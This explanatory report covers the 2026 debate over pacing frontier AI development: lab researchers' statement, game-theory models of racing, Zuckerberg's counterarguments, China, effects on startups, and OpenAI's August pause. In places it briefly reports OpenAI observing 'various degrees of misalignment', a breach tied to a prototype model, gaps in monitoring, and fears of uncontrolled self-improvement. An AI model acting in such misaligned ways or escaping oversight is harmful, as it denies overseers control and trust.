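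The most prominent signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now works at Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Astral Codex Ten did not find Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Demis Hassabis among the signatories, and none of their companies' accounts had endorsed the statement.

Altman's name was also missing from the statement, and he apparently never added it. It is not among the prominent signatories that thezvi listed on 29 July or Willison listed on 2 August. But Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios. In its endorsement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. That wording is as conditional as Altman's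 own sentence, and it places the need for pacing further in the future.

Seventy of the first signatories left comments, and many disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts governments with technology this powerful. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the labs were worried, but not that they would support any given law.

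### Two labs and a choice

The signatories say competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two parties who each act sensibly but end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives a simple version with illustrative numbers, where a higher number means a better outcome for that lab, counting both its business and its safety.

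| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to slow down, A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, because racing lets it pull ahead and take B's customers. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way. So both race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 if they had slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking the promise.

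Inspection can change this. Suppose the labs agree to slow down, and each will start racing again if inspectors catch the other cheating. A lab that cheats undetected gets 4 points, while one that is caught early gets 1, because then both race. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating yields an average of 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is above one third. A 2-point fine would lower that threshold to one fifth. Inspectors can therefore miss a lot of cheating and still deter both labs, but they have to catch it early. If they discover it only after it has produced a much better model, the lab that cheated still gets most of the 4 points.

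This is roughly what the experts in Nolan's article wanted from government. They wanted a neutral party that could confirm a slowdown is happening, and rules that bind every company at once. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, gave an example that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Two countries might agree to ban training runs above a certain size until alignment tests reach a certain standard, and each would need a way to check on the other. He thinks such checks are technically possible but hard, and compares them to the inspections under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

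Some of the technical work exists. thezvi points to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, which found that a model's internal computations can be reproduced exactly if a lab reports enough information. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of a lab's declared work to check whether the numbers matched. This would expose a false declaration but not reveal an undeclared data centre.

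Hashim also describes an easier problem than the one in the table. He thinks the labs may all be willing to stop if the others are. That would be true if the winner would be so frightened of what it was building that racing past a lab that had slowed down was worth less than 3, say 2. Lab A would then want to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so slowing down is better when q is above one half.

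In this version an open letter can help by itself, because it gives each lab more reason to expect that the others will slow down too. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs see that the others also want to slow down. In the original version that knowledge doesn't help, because both labs already know they would be better off slowing down together, and they race anyway.

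Which version is closer to the truth depends on the people who make the decisions, and most signatories are not among them. A frightened researcher may put the value of winning at 2 while the company's investors put it at 4. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to the AI narrative, so investors in companies other than the labs also had money that depended on continued progress.

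Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, rejected the prisoner's dilemma framing altogether. thezvi quotes his view that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, even if rivals carried on. He thought the situation was too dangerous, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. In the table, he would put the value of both labs racing well below 0, so a lab facing a racing rival should drop out.

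In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the best reason to doubt this. He estimates that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10%, because its researchers would move to other labs and the cloud providers would find other customers. If so, the lab that stops gives up its business and influence but still faces nearly all of the danger. The dispute is about how many people would follow the first lab to stop, which nobody knows. In August, thezvi disagreed with Irving, but much less confidently than he had two weeks earlier.

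Antitrust law also limits what American labs can agree among themselves. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, proposed a consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It would fund independent testing, monitor how labs use their models internally and enforce coordinated delays. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

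### Zuckerberg and concentrated power

*The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, is mainly about who should control AI. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him as saying that the question was not whether superintelligence would exist "but who will have access to it". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* adds his warning that it "seems dangerous" to believe that only extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. He also said he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

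All of this relates to speed only indirectly, because a body able to hold back every lab would need a great deal of power over all of them. Some signatories of the statement shared the worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown "centralize control of AI into a few hands", but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad.

In a longer essay on 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that labs copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He says any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could therefore put American leadership at risk. He accepts that if American labs got further ahead, taking more time over new risks might lead to safer solutions.

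His alternative to delay is to start the defence earlier. Labs would give the government copies of their models partway through training, along with engineers to help find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the models are released. This would serve the same purpose as the time Altman wants to give society to "harden". It would help less with an accident like the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI was still testing.

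Zuckerberg's broader argument relies on what he calls a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, nobody else would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use them to secure every system. This works only if defenders install fixes about as fast as attackers find flaws. He answers that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, but that would do little for a small firm attacked tomorrow unless someone used that power to protect it.

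Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, where he describes the same trap as the signatories. Any lab that doesn't let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself "will inherently fall behind", he writes, and a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. He proposes that labs build enough capacity to compete at self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But by his figure, a system running on 5% of the world's computing power could do five times as much as all of that power does today. Giving people the other 95% would not preserve the balance unless they received the same improvements very quickly. He hopes several labs might reach this point at around the same time.

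Zuckerberg also says that the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if self-improving systems show any sign of harmful behaviour. That is fairly close to "we may have to pace", but he would wait for evidence of harm before the labs coordinate, whereas the statement calls on governments to build the means of coordinating first.

Meta's researchers were more worried. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote when he signed that society might not be ready for the rate of progress, and that frontier labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

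Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a harsher accusation about power, calling pacing "an unrealistic proposal that seems mostly geared to political control of AI". He was criticizing a proposal by Amodei, however, not Altman's July podcast remark. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* archive lists the article above his coverage of Nvidia's earnings and a later interview about Astra with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which suggests that he wrote it in late August at the earliest. When he wrote about the breach, he found the lessons "more encouraging than people realize".

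### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, four days before the podcast, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter called Open Weights and American AI Leadership. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted his first tweet about the letter.

The letter argues against restricting models that anyone can download. It says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure", and that a larger community can find and fix weaknesses in open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique. Nvidia had a commercial reason to agree, because a chip seller does better with many customers than with a few powerful ones. According to Stratechery's summary of Thompson's article, everything Nvidia does is "about avoiding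 a consolidated world".

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said the request came only days after the same labs had championed openness. That was true of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, which did not sign the open-weights letter. Anthropic published its own position three days later, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but warning that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

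A company can consistently support both documents, because the letter is about who may use existing models, while the statement is about how fast AI systems build new ones. *We Should Slow Down* calls for the government to slow AI down and also expresses pride in the open-weights companies, because a future with two corporate gatekeepers seems dark.

In practice the two aims conflict. If the leading labs slowed down, open models would narrow the gap, helped by distillation. Defenders would then have less time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed lab and anyone being able to download it. Inspectors would also have many more companies to watch. OpenAI acknowledged the problem by offering to work on pacing "alongside other labs and the open-source community", but the offer does not solve it.

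### China

The most common objection to slowing down was that the United States might lose ground to China, and many signatories took it seriously. Hashim separates two coordination problems. The US government could solve the competition among American labs by regulating them all, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the dangerous systems would arrive anyway. Alex Zhao of OpenAI made the same distinction in his comment, writing that coordination between American labs could be straightforward and that the arms race with China was the much larger threat.

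The signatories asked for an international effort, so this objection doesn't undermine their statement. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed while insisting that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. But the objection is relevant to whether anyone would ever use the tools. The table applies to two countries as well as two labs, and a country has more places to hide a data centre and more reason to suspect the other side.

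Opinion differed on how willing China was to cooperate. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote that it had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety. Hashim said that nobody knew whether Chinese companies saw the risks in the same way. He suspected that the signatories would want the official talks expected to start in September to consider whether both countries wanted to pause certain things, such as uncontrolled self-improvement. Ball thought the two countries could start with an agreement between themselves rather than wait for a global system. Such an agreement would be easier to negotiate, although open-weight models and researchers can cross borders.

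### Those who wanted more

Some OpenAI researchers, including Leo Gao, went well beyond Altman. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, another colleague, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder.

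Altman could have acted on one of their complaints without waiting for Anthropic or China. According to thezvi, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as he knew, only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. He thought hiring could not close the gap fast enough and leadership would have to move people off other projects. A lab that moved a few hundred researchers would lose some speed but learn things that made its products more reliable. thezvi argued that all the labs were underinvesting in this work, even judged by their own interests.

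Outside the labs, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, welcomed the statement but criticized it for "softpedaling". He thought it should have said that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", and called "pace" a weasel word. thezvi preferred Soares's sentence on the merits but defended "pace", because many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop". Altman's choice of the same verb had the same advantage, since people who disagree about whether AI should ever stop can agree that it may need pacing.

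Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an actual pause. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that thezvi reprints, he quoted each company's earlier commitment to halt development if a model became too dangerous, and told them the time to do so had come. He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did nothing.

Alexander asked for a smaller commitment in Astral Codex Ten. He wanted each lab to say explicitly that it supports a coordinated slowdown, and that it would slow down voluntarily if all its competitors agreed to. He borrowed the idea from Michael Trazzi, who had led protest marches to the labs' offices. A company that made this pledge would give up little if its rivals refused, although it might face an antitrust lawsuit. The pledge would also be much easier to hold someone to than "we may have to". Alexander noted that chief executives had informally said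 similar things and never followed up. Altman's podcast remark was another informal statement of this kind.

thezvi himself did not want a general pause, even after the breach. Before it, he had thought it too early to force a general slowdown, and the tools for one too poor, though he did want any lab that failed safety requirements to pause frontier training until it could meet them. His case for preparing anyway rests on how long preparation takes. Diplomacy, inspection methods and competent government agencies all need time to build, and if AI research becomes automated there may be very little between the first clear sign of trouble and the point where it's too late. A government that has prepared nothing will then either fail to act or, as he thinks more likely, grab whatever tools are at hand and use them badly.

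The usual reply is that better evidence, and better AI to help with safety research, will be available next year. Alexander pointed out that this is true every year, so it would always justify waiting. A better objection is that governments tend to use the powers they have, and a system for slowing dangerous research could protect incumbents or favoured companies. thezvi accepts that there are reasons to worry about this, and thinks they call for designing the system carefully. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta who signed, wanted any framework to rely on rigorous measurements of risk rather than arbitrary thresholds. She called pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world might never need, and thought that building the capacity for it should be a separate decision from using it.

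## What did it mean for companies that build products on frontier models?

An application company sells a product that runs on another company's model. A legal research tool, for instance, may combine the company's own software and its customers' documents with paid API requests to OpenAI or Anthropic. When the model improves, the product often improves with little work from the company. A founder can therefore build something that doesn't quite work yet and wait for a later model to fix it.

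Altman used to advise startups to count on OpenAI improving its models quickly. In a 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC, he said 95% of startups should do so, though many had so far assumed that models would stay much as they were, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. If GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, he said, OpenAI would "steamroll" companies that had built only on what GPT-4 could do. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested judging a company by how it reacts to the idea of a model 100 times better. He said companies that keep asking to try the newest model first are probably on the right track.

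The advice depends on how soon better models arrive. Suppose a model misreads long contracts. One founder writes software to catch its mistakes, while another leaves the problem for the next model to solve. If that model arrives in six months, the first founder has wasted a lot of work. If it takes two years, the second has spent that time selling a product that misreads contracts. Slower progress therefore makes it more worthwhile to work around a model's current faults. Altman's "may have to" was too weak to justify abandoning the bet on rapid improvement, but it was a reason to hedge that bet, for example with corrections that take little work to write and can be discarded later.

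Discussion of what pacing would do to customers often treated four different changes as one. A lab may train future models more slowly. It may finish a model on schedule but release it late, or to a few customers first. It may restrict who can use a released model, or what for. It may also raise prices or run out of computing capacity. Any of these can leave a customer without the model it wanted at the price it expected. Only slower training follows directly from Altman's remark, which was about the rate of development. Customers had already experienced the other three before he made it.

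### Slower training

"Every model release now wipes out a cohort of AI startups," Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow*, a newsletter article for founders and investors. His examples include "wrappers", which add little to somebody else's model, and tools for asking questions about one's documents. If he is right, slower training would give such companies more time between releases to find customers and build something the next model won't replace.

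Beliūnas thinks the fastest-growing application companies, such as the legal startup Harvey, do regulated work with many steps and either keep their customers' records or take responsibility for outcomes. It takes time to win a law firm's trust and fit into its procedures, and a better model shortens the process only a little. But he writes that these companies get stronger with every new model, so slower progress in frontier models would hold them back somewhat too.

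His subtitle is harder to reconcile with this. He warns there that the labs "will absorb every AI product that gets better when their models do". Taken literally, that would include Harvey, but presumably he means products that improve only because the model does. That is an important qualification to Altman's 2024 advice, since a product can benefit from every new model and still be easy for the lab to copy.

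In *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Monasterio (2026) argues that AI companies without a real edge should expect to lose. Slower training would only delay that loss for a company that used the extra months just to sell the same wrapper.

Companies whose products need a better model than any now available would suffer most from a slowdown. For example, a hypothetical startup with enough money for 12 months is building a bookkeeping agent, and it needs a model that can handle tasks four times as long as today's best model can. That requires two doublings of task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate that the evaluator METR reported in November 2026, the startup would wait 7.2 months. At half that speed, it would wait 14.4 months and run out of money before the model was available.

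| What the lab does | Wait for the model | Effect on the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current speed | 7.2 months | 4.8 months left to launch and sell |
| Keeps its speed but releases the model six weeks late | About 8.6 months | About 3.4 months left |
| Advances at half speed | 14.4 months | Runs out of money 2.4 months too early |

A one-time delay of six weeks adds six weeks to the wait for any model, but a slower rate of progress lengthens the wait in proportion. Pacing would therefore delay the most ambitious products the most, since they need models that are further off. In 12 months at the current rate, the length of task a model can handle would grow about tenfold. At half speed it would grow about 3.2 times, slightly less than this startup needs.

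A slowdown of less than half could still sink the company. If the startup needed three months to turn the new model into sales or another round of investment, the model would have to arrive by month nine. That allows 4.5 months per doubling, so the company could survive a slowdown of at most a fifth.

The same slowdown would help a company that sells bookkeeping software such a model would replace, giving it 14.4 months to prepare instead of 7.2.

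The example is simplified. Labs release models in jumps, the startup could cut its costs, and a model that can finish a long task may still not do so reliably enough for an accountant. Progress may also never slow to half speed. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. If pacing means only that, the startup would get its model in less than 7.2 months, though perhaps later than it would have without pacing.

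### Late and staged releases

Customers had to wait for a late release shortly before Altman spoke. US officials judged that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that led to restrictions on two Anthropic models. Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers.

A staged release can be worse for an application company than slower training, because it puts some customers ahead of others, while slower training holds back everyone who depends on that lab. If two startups sell similar security software and only one can use the stronger tier, the other may lose customers for reasons unrelated to its product. Large, well-known companies will presumably qualify for early access more easily.

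A delayed release is also harder to plan around. In September, Altman told Axios he suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace "from here on". The Next Web took this as a promise to release models more slowly than their capabilities would allow, but he could just as well have meant training. A founder would want to know which he meant. The founder has some time if the lab hasn't trained the next model, but a finished model waiting for approval could arrive next week and make obsolete whatever the founder built in the meantime.

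The Motley Fool argued, in commentary for investors, that stricter vetting of AI models might strengthen Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, which already spend billions on security, auditing and infrastructure. Small AI startups might no longer be able to afford to release a frontier model, especially if regulators expected outside experts to attack it first and report what they found. The Motley Fool owns and recommends shares in all three companies, though the article's writer says he owns none.

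In September, critics raised the related worry that a slowdown among the biggest AI companies could consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others were trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* for the American broadcaster NPR. This worry resembles the charge of regulatory capture, but it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result.

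Both arguments apply mainly to companies that make models. A startup that sells bookkeeping software built on OpenAI's API doesn't release a frontier model, and OpenAI does the testing. The startup would be affected indirectly, through higher prices or fewer labs to buy from. It would have more to fear if it began training its own models, as several application companies did in 2026, but even then it would probably be too small for the full licensing scheme in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

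### Restricted access

Anthropic's customers had a worse experience than OpenAI's. Nolan reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service entirely for several weeks. Companies waiting for the delayed GPT-5.6 could keep selling their existing products, but any that had already built Fable 5 or Mythos 5 into theirs would have had to find a substitute at once or apologise to their customers.

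When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also quietly reduced the model's performance for customers who were using it to build their own AI software or hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After a public backlash, the company said it would at least tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Without that notice, a developer may spend days looking for a fault in its own code when the model has become worse at certain tasks.

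Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a more drastic prediction in April. According to The Decoder, he said that eventually "only the model creators" would be able to use the strongest models, and everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. Casado is an investor in the coding startup Cursor and sits on its board. Cursor buys models from Anthropic and competes with Anthropic's own coding tool, so he was well placed to judge the question but also had a financial interest in it.

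His prediction shows why application companies should care whether labs slow their training or only their releases. If a lab slows its training, the lab and its customers both wait longer for a better model to build on. If it trains at full speed and slows only its releases, its staff can work with a better model than its customers can buy, and some of those customers are its competitors. A lab might have good safety reasons for this, since it can watch its own staff more closely than the public, but its customers would still fall behind.

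Some restrictions had nothing to do with safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought the startup. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of its terms by Musk's businesses. European law gives customers rights when they want to leave a supplier, but those rights are little help when the supplier ends the contract.

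Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, had spent July warning that closed models give their providers "immense leverage". His example was Anthropic, which cut off the coding startup Windsurf while building its own coding tool. Mensch was also promoting his own company, which offers open-weight models as the alternative.

Customers also worry about giving the labs their intellectual property. On 9 July, Semafor quoted Will Wilson, chief executive of the debugging startup Antithesis, who said companies had to use the labs' products "to stay in the race". He said this meant sending their intellectual property to somebody who might be trying to replace them. The labs say they will not use customers' data in this way. Wilson also said he wasn't scared of Anthropic and was enjoying Fable 5.

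### Prices and capacity

Harvey's falling gross margin was a more immediate problem for the company than pacing. The direct costs of providing its service rose from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue at the start of 2026 to $1.50 by June, which took its gross margin from about 50% to minus 50%. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, attributes the fall to the models Harvey rented.

The cause was partly increased use. Harvey updated its agents in March, and customers used them so much more that the company reports a twentyfold rise in tokens over the year. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge business customers for usage on top of a subscription, so an improvement that makes a product more useful can also make it less profitable unless the application company can charge for the extra use. In his 2024 advice, Altman treated better models as plainly good for the startups that build on them and did not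 mention this risk.

In the autumn, prices at the two biggest labs were moving in different directions. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report in The Information that Anthropic had begun ending discounts for large customers once those customers reached the usage limits in their contracts, while OpenAI was cutting prices to catch up. Competition for customers explains this better than caution about training, which would probably have moved both companies' prices the same way, since both were talking about pacing by then.

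Customers had some power too. In November, Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, in The Information's newsletter, described big companies renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Sellers usually try to get a larger commitment at renewal, but some customers weren't agreeing to one.

Capacity had been a problem since at least the spring. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting usage more strictly and having more outages, and that frequent downtime had driven some business customers to its competitors. Wade Foster, chief executive of the automation company Zapier, told the journalist Dave Lee for *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Zapier often switches models, partly for reliability. "The whole industry is compute constrained," he said.

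In August, Siegler considers whether labs were holding models back because they had run out of capacity or because they disliked what they saw at the frontier. It is hard to tell from outside, but the two would affect customers differently. A lab that trained less out of caution could use the spare chips to serve customers, who might then get fewer outages and perhaps lower prices, while a lab that was short of chips would have none to spare.

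### Did companies change their plans?

There is no good public evidence that Altman's remark led any application company to change its product, its supplier or its schedule. The most direct report of a reaction, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* in The Information, covers the later pledges by both companies to slow down.

The customers in her headline might be startups that buy models from the labs and fear a delay, or they might be the people who buy from startups. The second reading fits better with her description of the pledges' "real effects", which was that more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington had become alert to the risks of AI. On that reading, talk of pacing was affecting demand for AI products. A hospital that hears OpenAI's chief executive worry about his own models may ask harder questions before it buys anything that runs on them,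 even if the models keep improving on schedule.

Violetta Bonenkamp, who runs startups in Europe, tied Altman's comments to business planning. On her blog, she told other founders to list what would break if prices changed, access shifted or "a safety-driven delay hits a release schedule". Bonenkamp (2026), in *Sam Altman News*, suggests they work out which features depend on which model, find backup suppliers, and decide which features they could drop or have staff do by hand. This advice is sensible, but it would have been just as sensible before the podcast. She doesn't name a company that followed it because of Altman, and her post is promotional in places.

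Companies did switch models in 2026, mostly to save money. In August, Harvey released its own model, made by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Constantin reports that Harvey's margin turned positive again after this and other changes. Abridge is building a clinical model on open weights from Nvidia, and Decagon sends 80% of its customers' queries to its own models. Karim Atiyeh, co-chief executive of the finance company Ramp, said that training a model "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make sense. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and General Catalyst are funding the shift.

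Harvey's margin had collapsed by June, before Altman mentioned pacing on the podcast, so his remark can't have been the original reason for Harvey's move. It might have encouraged other companies that were already considering a similar move, but those companies talk about cost.

A second supplier or an open-weight model would protect a company from only some problems. Either helps if one lab raises its prices, has an outage or cuts the customer off. A company with a tested backup could have kept working through the Fable 5 suspension, perhaps with a worse product. If a single lab delays a release, a customer can switch to a rival with a comparable model.

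Switching suppliers or using open-weight models wouldn't help much if all the leading labs slowed their training together, which is what Altman's "we" seemed to mean. The hypothetical bookkeeping startup needs a model better than any that exists, so no other supplier could provide it. Open-weight models that caught up during a slowdown would make existing abilities cheaper, but they wouldn't deliver new ones sooner unless their makers overtook the labs that had slowed down.

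Companies that build their own models still need frontier models for some tasks. At an investor forum, Anthropic showed a slide about startups training models and pointed out that Harvey still uses Anthropic's Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but Harvey's approach fits a pattern: application companies increasingly send easy work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one.

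On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued on a podcast that routing, or sending work to different specialised models, could change which companies make money from AI. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, released the podcast (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*). Both the firm and Delangue had a stake in whether he was right. Hugging Face distributes the open models that companies would route work to.

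Siegler sees Microsoft and Amazon adopting a similar strategy. Their chief executives have said they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, and he thinks they want to direct each customer to the right model at the right time. He asks whether the frontier will matter less than "a capable-enough model at a reasonable price". He isn't sure, because the frontier has mattered most until now. Both companies have also invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it easier for them to sound relaxed.

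By October, The Information was reporting that developers had grown less keen on the most advanced models (*Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*). If so, slower progress at the frontier would trouble most of them less than it would have in 2024. But the developers who are content with cheaper models already have products that work. A founder whose idea needs a much better model may not have started a company yet, and so won't be among the lab's customers.

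### What Altman told founders

Altman kept encouraging people to build on OpenAI's models after July, but his reasons changed. On 23 August, the podcaster David Senra released an interview with him, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in translation as *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) ("We overestimated how fast AI would change the world"). Altman said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He was wrong about the speed, because people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways.

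Altman himself still clicks through his email, copies and pastes between messaging apps and keeps to-do lists, although he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for computer work. He called this mainly a failure of product design and compared today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together well. He would not call the latest models smart enough, but he felt more limited by their lack of information about him and his work.

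This is rather different from the 2024 advice. If habits and poor products hold AI back more than the models do, a founder can achieve a lot without waiting for the next release. A founder who works out how to give an existing model the right company records, or how to get accountants to trust it, is working on the problem Altman now considers urgent. Pacing would do that founder little harm. It might even help, because customers would have longer to get used to one model before the next arrived.

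This view was convenient for Altman, since OpenAI was then holding back some of its training. It is also plausible, and he had an incentive to say the opposite, because OpenAI sells access to its models and raises money on the expectation that they will keep improving.

Altman also tried to reassure founders that OpenAI would not take all of their business. He told Senra he wanted it to be a platform company, with one AI service for people and businesses and an API that developers could use to build whatever they liked, rather than a company that made every application itself. According to Huxiu, he expected this to produce a new wave of small companies, and he mentioned good products that OpenAI had given up, including Sora and the web browser Atlas.

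The reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI dropped those products to concentrate scarce chips and staff on other things, not to make room for startups. One of those other things was general knowledge work, where many application companies sell. OpenAI could also hurt startups without launching competing products. When Altman talked about steamrolling startups in 2024, he said OpenAI would do it simply by improving its models, "not because we don't like you".

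Altman's most optimistic message came in September, when he claimed that there had never been a better time to start a company. Four days earlier, he had said that progress on safety would set OpenAI's pace. The Next Web quotes him as saying that with GPT-6 Astra, anyone who wants a company "now has genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He argued that software for a few thousand users never used to justify an engineer's salary, but that AI has made it cheap enough to be worth writing.

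The two messages are compatible, because the claim about startups concerns what a founder can do with a model that already exists. That claim does undercut the idea that startups need rapid progress at the frontier. Altman didn't dwell on the drawback that software also becomes cheap for competitors to build. If a company can build its product in a week, a competitor may copy it the week after.

The Next Web found little evidence either way. Americans filed more than three million applications to start businesses in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year, but the boom began during the pandemic, before chatbots were very useful. In July, investors valued Emergent, a company that helps people make software by describing it, at $1.5 billion. The valuation shows that investors believe the argument, but it doesn't show how many of the new businesses survive a year or keep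 their customers.

One of Altman's examples was someone who had written software with AI and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total. The person had built it with a model older than Astra.

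## Did OpenAI slow down afterwards?

OpenAI slowed part of its research for some weeks in July and August. On 28 August it restarted the largest of the training runs it had held back, and on 3 September it released its most capable model. During the autumn its executives spoke about limits more often, and more concretely than Altman had on the podcast, but they usually made the biggest steps conditional on other labs and governments. In this first test of Sean O'Kane's forecast that the labs would reverse their caution once their incentives changed, OpenAI resumed training quickly but talked more about caution.

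### The August pause

On 18 August, three weeks after the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that its pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release had lasted two weeks and was over. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, with no restart date.

OpenAI used the two-week pause to repair the weaknesses that the Hugging Face breach had exposed. Staff hardened the research environments, attacked them as an intruder would, and extended monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not some of the training and testing in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

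OpenAI restricted Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August, it concluded from preliminary evidence that the model might be at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework then required it to slow the model's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported. In this part of the slowdown, OpenAI was following a rule it had written for itself in 2023. It deserves credit for that, since nobody could have forced it to comply, but its compliance is weak evidence that Altman had changed his mind in July.

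Altman's third explanation concerned behaviour more than security. He told the journalist Alex Heath that research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment" had caused the decision, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. The summary also quotes him as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." This is much firmer than "we may have to pace", because it has a date and OpenAI itself was slowing down. In a podcast with Heath, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, he said that getting safety right was more important than "any company's momentum".

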